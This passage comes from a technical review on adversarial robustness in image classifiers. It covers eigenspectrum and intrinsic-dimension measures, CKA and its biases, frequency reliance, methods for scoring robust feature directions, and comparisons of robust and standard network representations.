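Intrinsic dimension can be larger or smaller than the participation ratio. A normally distributed cloud with network A's eigenvalues has an intrinsic dimension of 5, because it varies in all five directions, but a participation ratio of only 1.9. For the pixels of natural images from one CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues measured a participation ratio of about 10 and a TwoNN estimate of about 20.

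In high dimensions, the method relies on very small differences. The median ratio should be $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions but only 1.035 for twenty. Salvatore and colleagues treat their TwoNN values as lower bounds, because the estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension.

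Noise has the opposite effect, raising the estimate. Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, it correctly estimated 2 dimensions. With many more points, the estimate rose because the nearest neighbours were so close together that their distances mostly reflected noise. They therefore advise repeating the estimate at several sample sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. A newer method, in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), averages a function of the neighbour distances instead of fitting a line, so it doesn't need the exact distribution of the ratios.

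### Comparing two networks directly

Two networks can have the same eigenspectrum and still arrange the images quite differently. **Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) tests for this. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activation matrices of two networks for the same images in the same order. The linear version, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

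$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $XX^\top$ lists how similar network X's representations of each pair of images are, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the other network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two lists. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the two layers may have different widths.

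Rotating either representation or multiplying all its activations by a constant does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that is sensitive to such stretching. They proved that any measure unaffected by it gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as images, so it can't be used to distinguish between wide layers.

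A drawback of CKA is that directions with large variance dominate the score. If we delete the four small components of network A, its CKA with the original is 0.98, but if we delete the large one instead, it is 0.20. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports a similar result, in which removing the top component reduced CKA to 0.27. A robust and a standard network can therefore have a high CKA and still differ greatly in low-variance directions, which a classifier may use.

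None of the measures described so far changes when a representation is rotated, so none shows whether individual neurons correspond to individual features. Raju rotated one representation to align its axes with its principal components. CKA between the rotated and original representations was 1.000, but the rank correlation between input similarities computed from random halves of the neurons fell from 0.903 to near zero. These measures also don't count features that share dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to count them.

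### How the number of images changes the result

With $n$ images, at most $n - 1$ eigenvalues are above zero, so no count based on them can exceed $n - 1$. There is also a subtler bias. In a small sample, the large eigenvalues come out too large and the small ones too small, so the spectrum looks more concentrated than it is. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

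$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{images}} + \frac{1}{\text{neurons}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The middle term matters when researchers record only some of the neurons, which is common in brains but unnecessary in artificial networks. Without this term, two networks with true participation ratios of 50 and 500 would have measured ratios of about 33 and 83 on 100 images, which preserves their order but shrinks a tenfold difference to 2.5-fold. If the networks were tested on different numbers of images, even the order could be wrong.

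The bias arises because the formula multiplies activations from pairs of images, and some pairs contain the same image twice. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves out those pairs. Across a language model's layers, the uncorrected values were much too low but rose and fell in roughly the right pattern.

Noise raises the participation ratio because it adds variance in every direction. Adding 1 to each of network A's eigenvalues raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.6. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that this can distort comparisons between models with different amounts of noise. Among the language models in that study, the amount varied by a factor of seven hundred.

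For CKA, too few images make unrelated networks look similar. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for two matrices of independent random numbers. If both have $p$ columns and $n$ rows, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

For random representations with 512 neurons, CKA is 0.05 with 10,000 images but 0.84 with 100. Most of this false similarity comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, where each image is compared with itself. A debiased version of CKA removes this effect, and in Murphy and colleagues' tests it correctly showed no similarity between random matrices. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator can be far too low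 when researchers sample neurons as well as images, even if the full representations match perfectly. This error grows with the dimension of the representation.

### Choices that must be reported

Hadfield cites earlier work in which intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of a trained network. Two studies that measure different layers may therefore report different values and both be correct.

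**Centring and scaling.** Without centring, the mean activation acts as an extra direction with large apparent variance. If network A's mean activation vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to the network's five components, skipping centring adds an eigenvalue of 100 and lowers the participation ratio from 1.9 to 1.3. Some researchers also rescale every neuron to the same variance. If network A's five components were five uncorrelated neurons, rescaling would raise the participation ratio to 5.

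A measurement over images from all classes mixes the spread within classes with the distances between them. For example, if a network mapped every image of a class to a single point, the ten classes would form ten points. The participation ratio over the whole dataset could then be at most 9, and there would be no variance within a class.

The same network can have a different spectrum on clean and attacked images, because an attack can move representations in directions that clean images hardly use. Comparing a standard network on clean images with a robust network on attacked ones would therefore mix the effect of training with that of the attack. CKA also requires matching rows of the two representation matrices to come from the same input, and they no longer do if each network receives adversarial examples made against itself.

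### Five things called a spectrum

Papers on robustness also use "spectral" for several other objects. Only the first row of this table describes the geometry of representations in the sense used above.

| Spectrum of | What researchers compute | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix over many images | Representations vary a lot in that direction |
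| Weights | Eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for a layer's weight matrix $W$ | The layer amplifies inputs in that direction |
| Loss Hessian | Eigenvalues of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights | The loss curves steeply when the weights move that way |
| Input-output Jacobian | Singular values of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels, at one image | A small change to that image has a large effect on the outputs |
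| Image | Strength of each spatial frequency in the pixels, from a Fourier transform | The image has a strong pattern at that level of detail |

A line of research on weight matrices that Hadfield reviews uses the symbol α differently. There, the density of eigenvalues of size $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. According to that theory, well-trained layers have an α near 2. If the $i$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-a}$, this α equals $1 + 1/a$, so a *larger* value means *slower* decay, the reverse of the convention for activations. Hadfield notes that another common definition differs from this one by 1.

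The Jacobian is the measure most directly connected to attacks, because a small perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes the outputs by at most about ε times the Jacobian's largest singular value. But multiplying all the logits by ten makes the singular values ten times larger without changing any of the network's decisions. The participation ratio, effective rank and α of the logits stay the same.

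## Which image components and which directions in a network carry robust features?

We can split a photograph into coarse shapes and fine detail, or split a network's representation into principal components. If robust features always lay in the same part of either split, removing the other parts would make a network robust. Researchers have tried this with both images and representations.

### Are non-robust features high-frequency detail?

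A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of its cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels, the highest frequency is 112 cycles per image.

Early Fourier studies, including *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and colleagues, 2019), linked the adversarial examples of standard networks to high frequencies. Goh similarly found that fine-grained patterns were the least robust linear features of CIFAR-10 pixels. But other researchers later found successful perturbations at low frequencies too, and the frequencies varied between datasets.

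In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix. They used the singular value decomposition to split each matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much each contributes. Keeping only the first $k$ patterns gives a rank-$k$ image, which looks blurred when $k$ is small.

A standard ResNet-50 became more accurate on ImageNet as the rank of the images rose from 50 to 100, although the added components contain almost nothing a person would recognise. Adversarially trained networks improved much less over this range. They were less accurate than standard networks on full images but more than 20 percentage points more accurate on some low-rank images.

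The fine components help predict the label. When Jere and colleagues removed the three largest singular values from every CIFAR-10 training image, a network trained on the resulting images reached 28.02% accuracy on normal test images, well above chance. They also trained networks only on low-rank images and attacked those networks with targeted PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal test images | Attack success rate |
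|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full rank | 95.21% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 5 | 91.54% | 99.27% |
| ImageNet, full rank | 78.35% | 95.87% |
| ImageNet, rank 100 | 73.99% | 81.81% |
| ImageNet, rank 30 | 69.07% | 73.19% |

Low-rank training helped somewhat on ImageNet and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't show why it didn't help more. Rank-5 images may still contain plenty of non-robust features, or a network trained without fine detail may not learn to ignore it, so an attacker can still use it.

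Rank is also an imperfect substitute for frequency. An image made only of the lowest $k \times k$ frequencies has rank at most $k$, but a low-rank image can contain high frequencies. For example, an image of vertical stripes one pixel wide has rank 1 but the highest possible frequency.

### Changing which frequencies a network relies on

A stronger test is to change a network's reliance on certain frequencies and see whether its robustness changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* to explain the effect of neural guidance. Neural guidance trains a network to bring its penultimate representation closer to brain activity recorded while people looked at images. Earlier work had guided ResNet-18s with recordings from seven visual areas, and recordings from areas later in the visual pathway made the networks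 more robust.

Shao and colleagues first measured which frequencies each network relied on. They attacked each network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and calculated how the power of the successful perturbations was spread over frequencies, because an attack with a limited budget should concentrate on the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. Across ten guided and control networks, they then correlated the change in each frequency band's share of power with the gain in robustness, both relative to an ordinary network.

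| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The more robust networks relied less on the finest detail, as the common account predicts. But the strongest correlation was with the 28–56 band, which is still fairly fine. Earlier research had found that people need this band most to recognise objects.

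These correlations don't show that frequency reliance causes robustness. Most of the ten networks differ in how far along the visual pathway their guidance came from, so anything else that changes along the pathway would also correlate with robustness.

To test for a causal effect, the team trained new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of every frequency outside a chosen band. Phase determines where the peaks of each wave fall, so scrambling it destroys shapes but leaves the power at each frequency unchanged. They trained five networks per condition and confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the chosen band. They then attacked the networks at seven ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

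Networks biased towards the 28–56 band were less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Biasing networks towards both this band and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. A bias towards low frequencies alone had little effect. Robustness was equal to or slightly above the baseline according to the results section, but equal or lower according to the methods section.

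A separate comparison used the same training recipe for the low-frequency and guided networks. One low-frequency network shifted its reliance up to four times as far as the guided networks, but was only about as robust as a guided network with a minimal shift. Another shifted about twice as far and was not more robust than any of the seven guided networks.

Frequency reliance therefore explains little of the benefit of neural guidance. It might matter more for adversarial training, which the study did not use. Still, the results are evidence against treating any frequency band as containing only robust or only non-robust features. A band can contain both, especially if they are entangled.

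### Scoring directions in the penultimate layer

Inside a network, the natural components to test are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, use them in a defence that edits a trained network without retraining it. Let $\phi(x)$ be the penultimate representation of an image and $\beta_c$ the final layer's weights for class $c$. The method works as follows:

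1. Compute $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top$ over the training images. (This version does not subtract the mean.)
2. Find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
3. Score each eigenvector for each class:

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$$

4. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring eigenvectors for each class and pool them.
5. Project the final layer's weights onto the space that these eigenvectors span.

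A direction scores highly if representations both vary a lot along it and the classifier gives it weight. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, and the class weights along them are 0.1 and 1. Their scores are 0.1 and 1, so the direction with less variance ranks higher.

Only the final weights change, so the edited network runs as fast as the original. Singh and colleagues usually set $K$ to the number of classes, because the eigenvalues in their CIFAR-10 networks dropped sharply after the tenth. Each cell in the table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD before and after the edit.

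| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% | 9.63% → 11.00% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Adversarial, with TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

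The gains for adversarially trained networks are small but appear in every row. Editing the second-to-last layer instead of the last lowered the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 42.20% to 36.06%.

Some of the measurements are doubtful. For a larger network from the RobustBench leaderboard, the paper reports that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 60.72%. But it also reports 60.21% under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than accuracy under FAB alone. If the FAB figure is right, the gain is at most about 0.7 points.

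The direct PGD attacks were also too weak in some cases. A network trained with another loss, from Carlini and Wagner, kept 40.01% accuracy under direct attack, but only 3.92% on adversarial examples made for its edited version. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the edited network produces stronger attacks. It also means the direct attack made the original network look much more robust than it was, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

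### What the score leaves out

The score comes from a lower bound on how well the kept directions predict a class under attack. When the kept directions are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the bound is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \lambda_i(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2 \;-\; L\,\Delta\,\|\beta_c\|\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \beta_c^\top\Sigma\beta_c}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the ℓ2 budget, $\sigma^2$ bounds the label noise, and $L$ is the most the representation can move per unit of change in the image. The sum measures usefulness on clean images, and the subtracted term is a penalty for the attack.

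The penalty is the same whichever directions we keep, so the directions that maximise the bound are the most useful ones. Singh and colleagues prove as a separate result that the most robust directions are also the most informative, but this follows from using one value of $L$ for every direction. The score does not account for how far an attack can move the representation along each eigenvector.

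Their argument that robust directions largely coincide with high-variance ones is also theoretical. It relies on the factor $\lambda_i$ in the score and requires the direction to line up with the classifier's weights. They add that gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. In a linear model on fixed representations, the weight along $u_i$ after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ has reached a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t$ of its final value. After 50 steps, the fraction is 99% for a direction with $\eta\lambda_i = 0.1$ and 5% for one with $\eta\lambda_i = 0.001$.

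The standard network is the best evidence against a simple link between high scores and robustness. Keeping only its highest-scoring directions lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points, and robust accuracy was still only 4.35% under the ℓ∞ attack, so most of those directions must have been easy to attack.

### Robust features from a graph of the data

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) look for a function that varies across the dataset but changes little when every point moves by up to the attacker's distance, ε. They ignore the labels, so such a function need not be useful.

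Their construction turns the dataset into a graph. Each data point is a node, and an edge joins two points if their distance is at most a threshold $T$. If $A$ is the matrix of edges and $D$ is the diagonal matrix that lists how many edges each node has, the graph's Laplacian is $L = D - A$. For any assignment of values $v_i$ to the points,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{joined}} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

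This sum is small when neighbouring points have similar values. A constant function makes it zero but carries no information. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, $v_2$, minimises the sum among assignments with mean zero and a fixed variance. Garg and colleagues use its entries as the feature values and take further features from later eigenvectors.

An attack that moves every point by up to ε can change the distance between two points by up to 2ε. It can therefore add or remove only edges between points whose distance is within 2ε of $T$. Let $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ be the eigenvalues of the graphs with thresholds $T + 2\varepsilon$ and $T - 2\varepsilon$. The main theorem says that, apart from a possible change of sign, the attack moves the vector of feature values by at most

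$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}}$$

Suppose the data form two clusters, where points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. Let $T = 6\varepsilon$. No attack can create an edge between the clusters, so $\lambda_2^+ = \lambda_2^- = 0$ and the bound is zero. The feature has one value on each cluster and is perfectly robust.

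Now suppose each cluster has 50 points, and the wider threshold joins every point to exactly one point in the other cluster. Then $\lambda_2^+ = 2$ and $\lambda_3^- = 50$, so the bound rises to 0.57. For comparison, two perpendicular feature vectors would be 1.41 apart.

Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an attack can change any function with the required variation. Under certain conditions on the data and the budget, the bound implies that if the graph's features are not robust, no robust features exist. Since an accurate classifier must also vary across the data, the result also limits how robust a classifier can be, and this limit depends on the dataset and the attacker's distance rather than on the network.

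A robust eigenvector might still be no help in identifying the class if, for example, it only separates bright photographs from dark ones. Garg and colleagues report good results from a linear classifier trained on these features, but they tested it with attacks made for other models and say that stronger attacks might reduce its accuracy further.

### Features from a network's kernel

A related method uses similarities that come from the network instead of the attacker's distance. The neural tangent kernel treats two images as similar if a small change to the weights affects the network's output on both in a similar way:

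$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top \nabla_w f(x')$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $w$ its weights. For an extremely wide network trained with a small learning rate, this kernel hardly changes during training. The trained network's output is then a formula in the kernel, the training images $X$ and their labels $Y$.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split this output into features. If the kernel matrix of the training images has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, then

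$$f(x) = \sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x, X)^\top v_i v_i^\top Y$$

Each $f^{(i)}$ is itself a classifier, so they measured its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images and its robustness by its accuracy under an FGSM attack on that feature alone. Ilyas and colleagues define both using correlation instead.

They tested fully connected and convolutional kernels on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 classes car and airplane. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and looked much the same across architectures. For one car image, the fourth feature seemed to respond to the main colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. Many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and their gradients looked like noise.

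Training fits the features with large eigenvalues first. A wide network would therefore learn mostly robust features early and add useful non-robust ones later, gaining clean accuracy but losing robustness.

The kernel can predict the behaviour of real networks that are trained to stay close to the theory. Perturbations computed from it fooled two-layer networks of this kind, with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, about as well as direct attacks did. Ordinary image classifiers do not stay close to the theory.

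Tsilivis and Kempe then built new classifiers from only the most robust features. On cars and airplanes, this gave some robustness, and an intermediate number of features worked best. On the ten MNIST digits, no selection of features was both reasonably accurate and robust. This may be because each feature had to resist only an attack on itself, while an attack on the whole classifier can shift many features slightly in the same direction.

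They also compared standard and adversarial training in ordinary convolutional networks, whose kernels change during training. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for a larger share of the kernel's sum of squared eigenvalues, and the leading eigenvectors rotated substantially. Adversarial training therefore seems to create new leading features and give existing ones more weight, which would explain why selecting from a standard network's features is not enough.

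Singh and colleagues later proved that, under a smoothness assumption, a perturbation changes the $i$-th kernel feature by at most an amount proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. The bound supports the observed pattern, but it is only an upper limit, so a feature with a small eigenvalue may still be robust. The constant in the bound may also be large.

### Does high variance make a direction robust?

Goh's formula for linear features shows when variance and robustness go together. Take a direction of unit length in a layer, with mean zero and variance $\lambda$, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with the label. If the layer is linear and an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can shift the representation along this direction by $s\varepsilon$, then the correlation under attack is

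$$\rho - \frac{s\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

In raw pixel space, $s$ is 1 for every direction, so of two equally useful directions, the one with more variance is always more robust. Inside a network, $s$ can differ greatly between directions because layers amplify some patterns more than others. The robustness of equally useful directions then depends on the ratio $s/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which can't be computed from the eigenspectrum alone.

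The two-number example from earlier provides a counterexample. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have means $y$ and $0.2y$ and variances of 1 and 0.01 within each class, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.3. Suppose a layer multiplies $x_2$ by 10 and leaves $x_1$ alone. No information is lost, and the attacker still perturbs the original inputs. Over both classes together, the covariance matrices before and after this step are

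$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the scaling, the eigenvalues are 6 and 1, and the top eigenvector points along (1, 2). In the original inputs, this direction is $x_1 + 20x_2$, which is the most accurate classifier but very easy to attack.

| Representation | Variance along top eigenvector | Clean accuracy using it alone | Attacked accuracy using it alone |
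|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, x_2)$ | 99% | 85% | 76% |
| $(x_1, 10x_2)$ | 86% | 98.7% | 33% |

The top eigenvector is robust before the scaling and non-robust after it. In the scaled layer, its correlation with the label is 0.91 on clean data and −0.18 under attack. It aligns perfectly with the best classifier's weights, so requiring that alignment doesn't restore the link between variance and robustness. Robust Feature Inference with $K = 1$ would leave this classifier unchanged at 33%, although using $x_1$ alone would give 76%.

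A low-variance direction can also carry a robust feature. If the layer divided $x_1$ by 100, the variance of that coordinate would fall by a factor of 10,000, but its correlation with the label under attack would stay at 0.49.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) also treats usefulness and robustness as separate properties of a direction. It models linear classifiers when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Groups of directions in the model differ in both properties, and a classifier can defend some directions without losing accuracy.

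High variance and robustness therefore often occur together, but they don't have to. The link is strongest for raw pixels and for the leading features of wide-network kernels, and it is weak in the penultimate layer of the standard ResNet-18. To test the link in a trained network, researchers would need to measure both how much clean images vary along each eigenvector and how far attacks move representations along it.

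## Do robust and standard networks represent the same images differently?

Robust features might lie in particular directions within one network, and adversarial training might also change how a network arranges images as a whole. To test the second possibility, researchers have shown the same images to robust and standard networks. They have reconstructed images from each network's activations, compared their layers for similarity, swapped layers between networks and measured how far attacks move the representations.

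### Reconstructing an image from its activations

Representation inversion means searching for an image that produces given activations. Ilyas and colleagues used it to build their robustified training set. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) applied it to ResNet-50s they had trained on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, either in the standard way or against ℓ2 attacks. They used gradient descent to change a source image until its penultimate-layer activations matched those of a target image as closely as possible.

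With a standard network, the resulting image had nearly the same activations as the target but usually still looked like the source. With a robust network, it looked like the target, though not in every detail. The robust result also held for targets from classes not in the training data.

A ResNet-50 turns about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 activations, so many images must share each representation, and the network can't be inverted exactly. The experiment shows which of these images gradient descent finds from a given starting point. For a standard network, one is usually very close to the source, so two images can look unrelated and still have almost the same representation. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the ℓ2 distance between the new image and the source, a small change was enough to bring the standard network's representation close to the target's. For the robust network,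 this required a limit much larger than the perturbations allowed in training.

Some of this follows from robustness. Suppose changing an image by a distance ε never moves its representation by more than $r$. A longer change is a series of steps of length ε, so moving the representation by a distance $D$ takes a change of at least about $\varepsilon D / r$. Adversarial training restricts $r$ only near the training images, so this bound may not hold elsewhere. Where it holds, it explains why the reconstructed image must be far from the source, but not why it resembles the target, since most images far from the source are meaningless. It is therefore a separate finding that images with similar activations in a robust network tend to look similar to people.

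### Comparing layers with CKA

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared whole networks layer by layer using CKA, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The networks were Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ordinary ResNets on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two small subsets of ImageNet. The robust networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets.

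On clean images from all three datasets, the layers of a robust network had very low similarity to those of a standard network with the same architecture. The attack used in training mattered less. Networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks resembled each other about as much as two ℓ∞-trained networks did, although this similarity weakened in deep layers at larger attack budgets.

Within a standard network, neighbouring layers formed blocks, with high similarity between layers in the same block and low similarity to layers outside it. Within a robust network, even distant layers were similar, and the blocks mostly disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the blocks faded as the perturbation budget used in training rose from 2/255 to 16/255, and making the network eight times wider restored little of the block structure. Layers were also more similar to each other in a robust ResNet-18 than in a standard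 one under two other similarity measures.

Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that layers in robust networks are less specialised, because the harder task uses more of the network's capacity. CKA supports only part of this conclusion. A high CKA score between two layers means that they preserve a similar geometry, but the later layer may still change its input, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out.

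The third comparison used clean and attacked versions of the same images. In standard networks, CKA stayed high in the early layers, which made up as much as a third of the network on ImageNette and ImageWoof, but fell almost to zero by the final layer. In robust networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. The paper describes the early layers as largely unaffected by attacks, and calls the clean and attacked representations of robust networks indistinguishable by these measures.

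"Unaffected" is too strong, because the attack lowered the robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 87.6% to 44.2%. Each layer computes its output only from earlier ones, so the differences that changed its predictions must already have been present in the early layers, where CKA was high. A few directions with large variance can dominate CKA, so it can miss a small change that later layers amplify.

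### Are the early layers the same?

The early layers of robust and standard networks may differ from each other even if attacks barely change them in either network. Cianfarani and colleagues found a sign of this using adversarial examples made for a robust Wide ResNet. On these examples, CKA between the robust network and standard ones dropped right after the first layer. The examples also transferred poorly. A standard network of the same size still labelled 79% of them correctly, whereas examples made for a standard network left other standard networks with only 2% to 15% accuracy.

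*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found a similar difference in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It compared standard CLIP with two adversarially fine-tuned versions. The first block of each robust version had little similarity to any block of the standard model, while the standard model's first block was closer to the third to sixth blocks of the robust versions. The study then replaced the standard model's blocks one after another with robust ones, and most of the gain in robustness came from the initial stages.

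Early layers may also become more sensitive during ordinary training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) tracked CKA between the representations of clean and perturbed images during training. CKA declined steadily in the shallow layers, and more so for stronger corruptions, but only fluctuated in the deeper ones. This is another reason not to treat early layers as naturally robust. It doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, because a score can fall during training and still be high at the end, and corruptions are not worst-case attacks.

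### Do robust networks resemble each other?

If robust training leaves fewer features for a network to use, networks with different architectures might end up more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. They first argued that CKA overestimates similarity because different features often occur together in photographs.

Jones's blog post *a better index of similarity* gives the example of two networks, one with a neuron that detects cat ears and the other with a neuron that detects cat tails. Most pictures that show cat ears also show a cat tail, so the two neurons are strongly correlated and CKA is high, although the networks use different features. Inversion can reveal the difference. If we start with a picture of a toucan and change it until its activations in the tail-detecting network match those of a cat picture,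 we get a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat ears, and the ear neuron in the other network stays inactive.

CKA between nine standard architectures averaged 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and was much lower on inverted images. But as a network became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased. Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations, and that we would therefore learn about all of them by studying one.

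Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently proposed the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They applied it to the penultimate layers of two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older architecture without skip connections) trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNets scored highly mainly with each other after standard training, but networks with different architectures also scored highly after adversarial training.

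The increase on inverted images partly reflects Engstrom and colleagues' finding. An image inverted through a standard network still looks like its source, so a second network may represent it as the source, which gives a low score. An image inverted through a robust network looks like the target, so any competent classifier will probably respond to the target's features. The score can therefore rise because the images are more recognisable, even if the two networks use somewhat different features.

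Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the proposal more broadly. They trained or obtained convolutional networks with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and on a subset with 100 classes, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared the penultimate layers of networks with the same dataset and budget, using four measures:

- CKA.
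- Orthogonal Procrustes similarity, which rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.
- Neighbour overlap, the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common.
- A topological measure, which compares features such as clusters and loops.

Similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets for inverted images, but for ordinary images the increase was clear only on full ImageNet. For ordinary images from the other two datasets, neighbour overlap was the only measure significantly correlated with robustness. The four measures mostly gave similar results, so the dataset mattered more than the choice of measure.

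The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because those networks had low robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.5 reached 37.67%, about half the robust accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50 at the same budget. Better training might have produced a clearer trend. But Cianfarani and colleagues also found that robust CIFAR-10 networks of different widths were similar in their early layers and differed in the last block, while standard networks showed the opposite pattern.

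Klabunde and colleagues found that two networks gave an ordinary image the same label less often as robustness rose. Lower accuracy probably contributes, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. However, agreement was well below the maximum that their accuracies allowed.

Two networks can have very similar representations and still label many images differently. The final classifier seems to cause much of this disagreement. Among the most robust ImageNet networks, representations were no less similar for images on which the predictions differed, and by CKA and two of the other measures they were slightly more similar. The researchers then replaced each network's final layer with a new linear classifier and trained only that layer. The new classifiers were less accurate but agreed with each other more than the original ones had. The researchers suggest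 that the original classifiers did not have enough time to converge after the layers below them had settled.

### What CKA leaves out

Representations with a high CKA score can still differ in ways that matter, as the attacked images show. A low score can also exaggerate a difference, because CKA changes when a layer stretches some directions more than others. In the earlier two-number example, one representation is $(x_1, x_2)$ and the other is $(x_1, 10x_2)$. The two numbers are correlated, $x_1$ varies much more than $x_2$, and the CKA is only 0.67 with the covariance matrices given there. Both representations contain the same information, and a linear layer could convert one into the other.

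Klabunde and colleagues list other problems from the literature. A few images can dominate the score, and in early layers the choice of images can determine it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA needed about 10,000 ImageNet images to become stable. A version that gives more weight to nearby points needed 30,000 and depended more on which images the researchers chose.

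Despite these problems, the low scores between robust and standard networks still show that the dominant directions of variation differ. They don't show whether one network could use the other's representation.

### Swapping layers between networks

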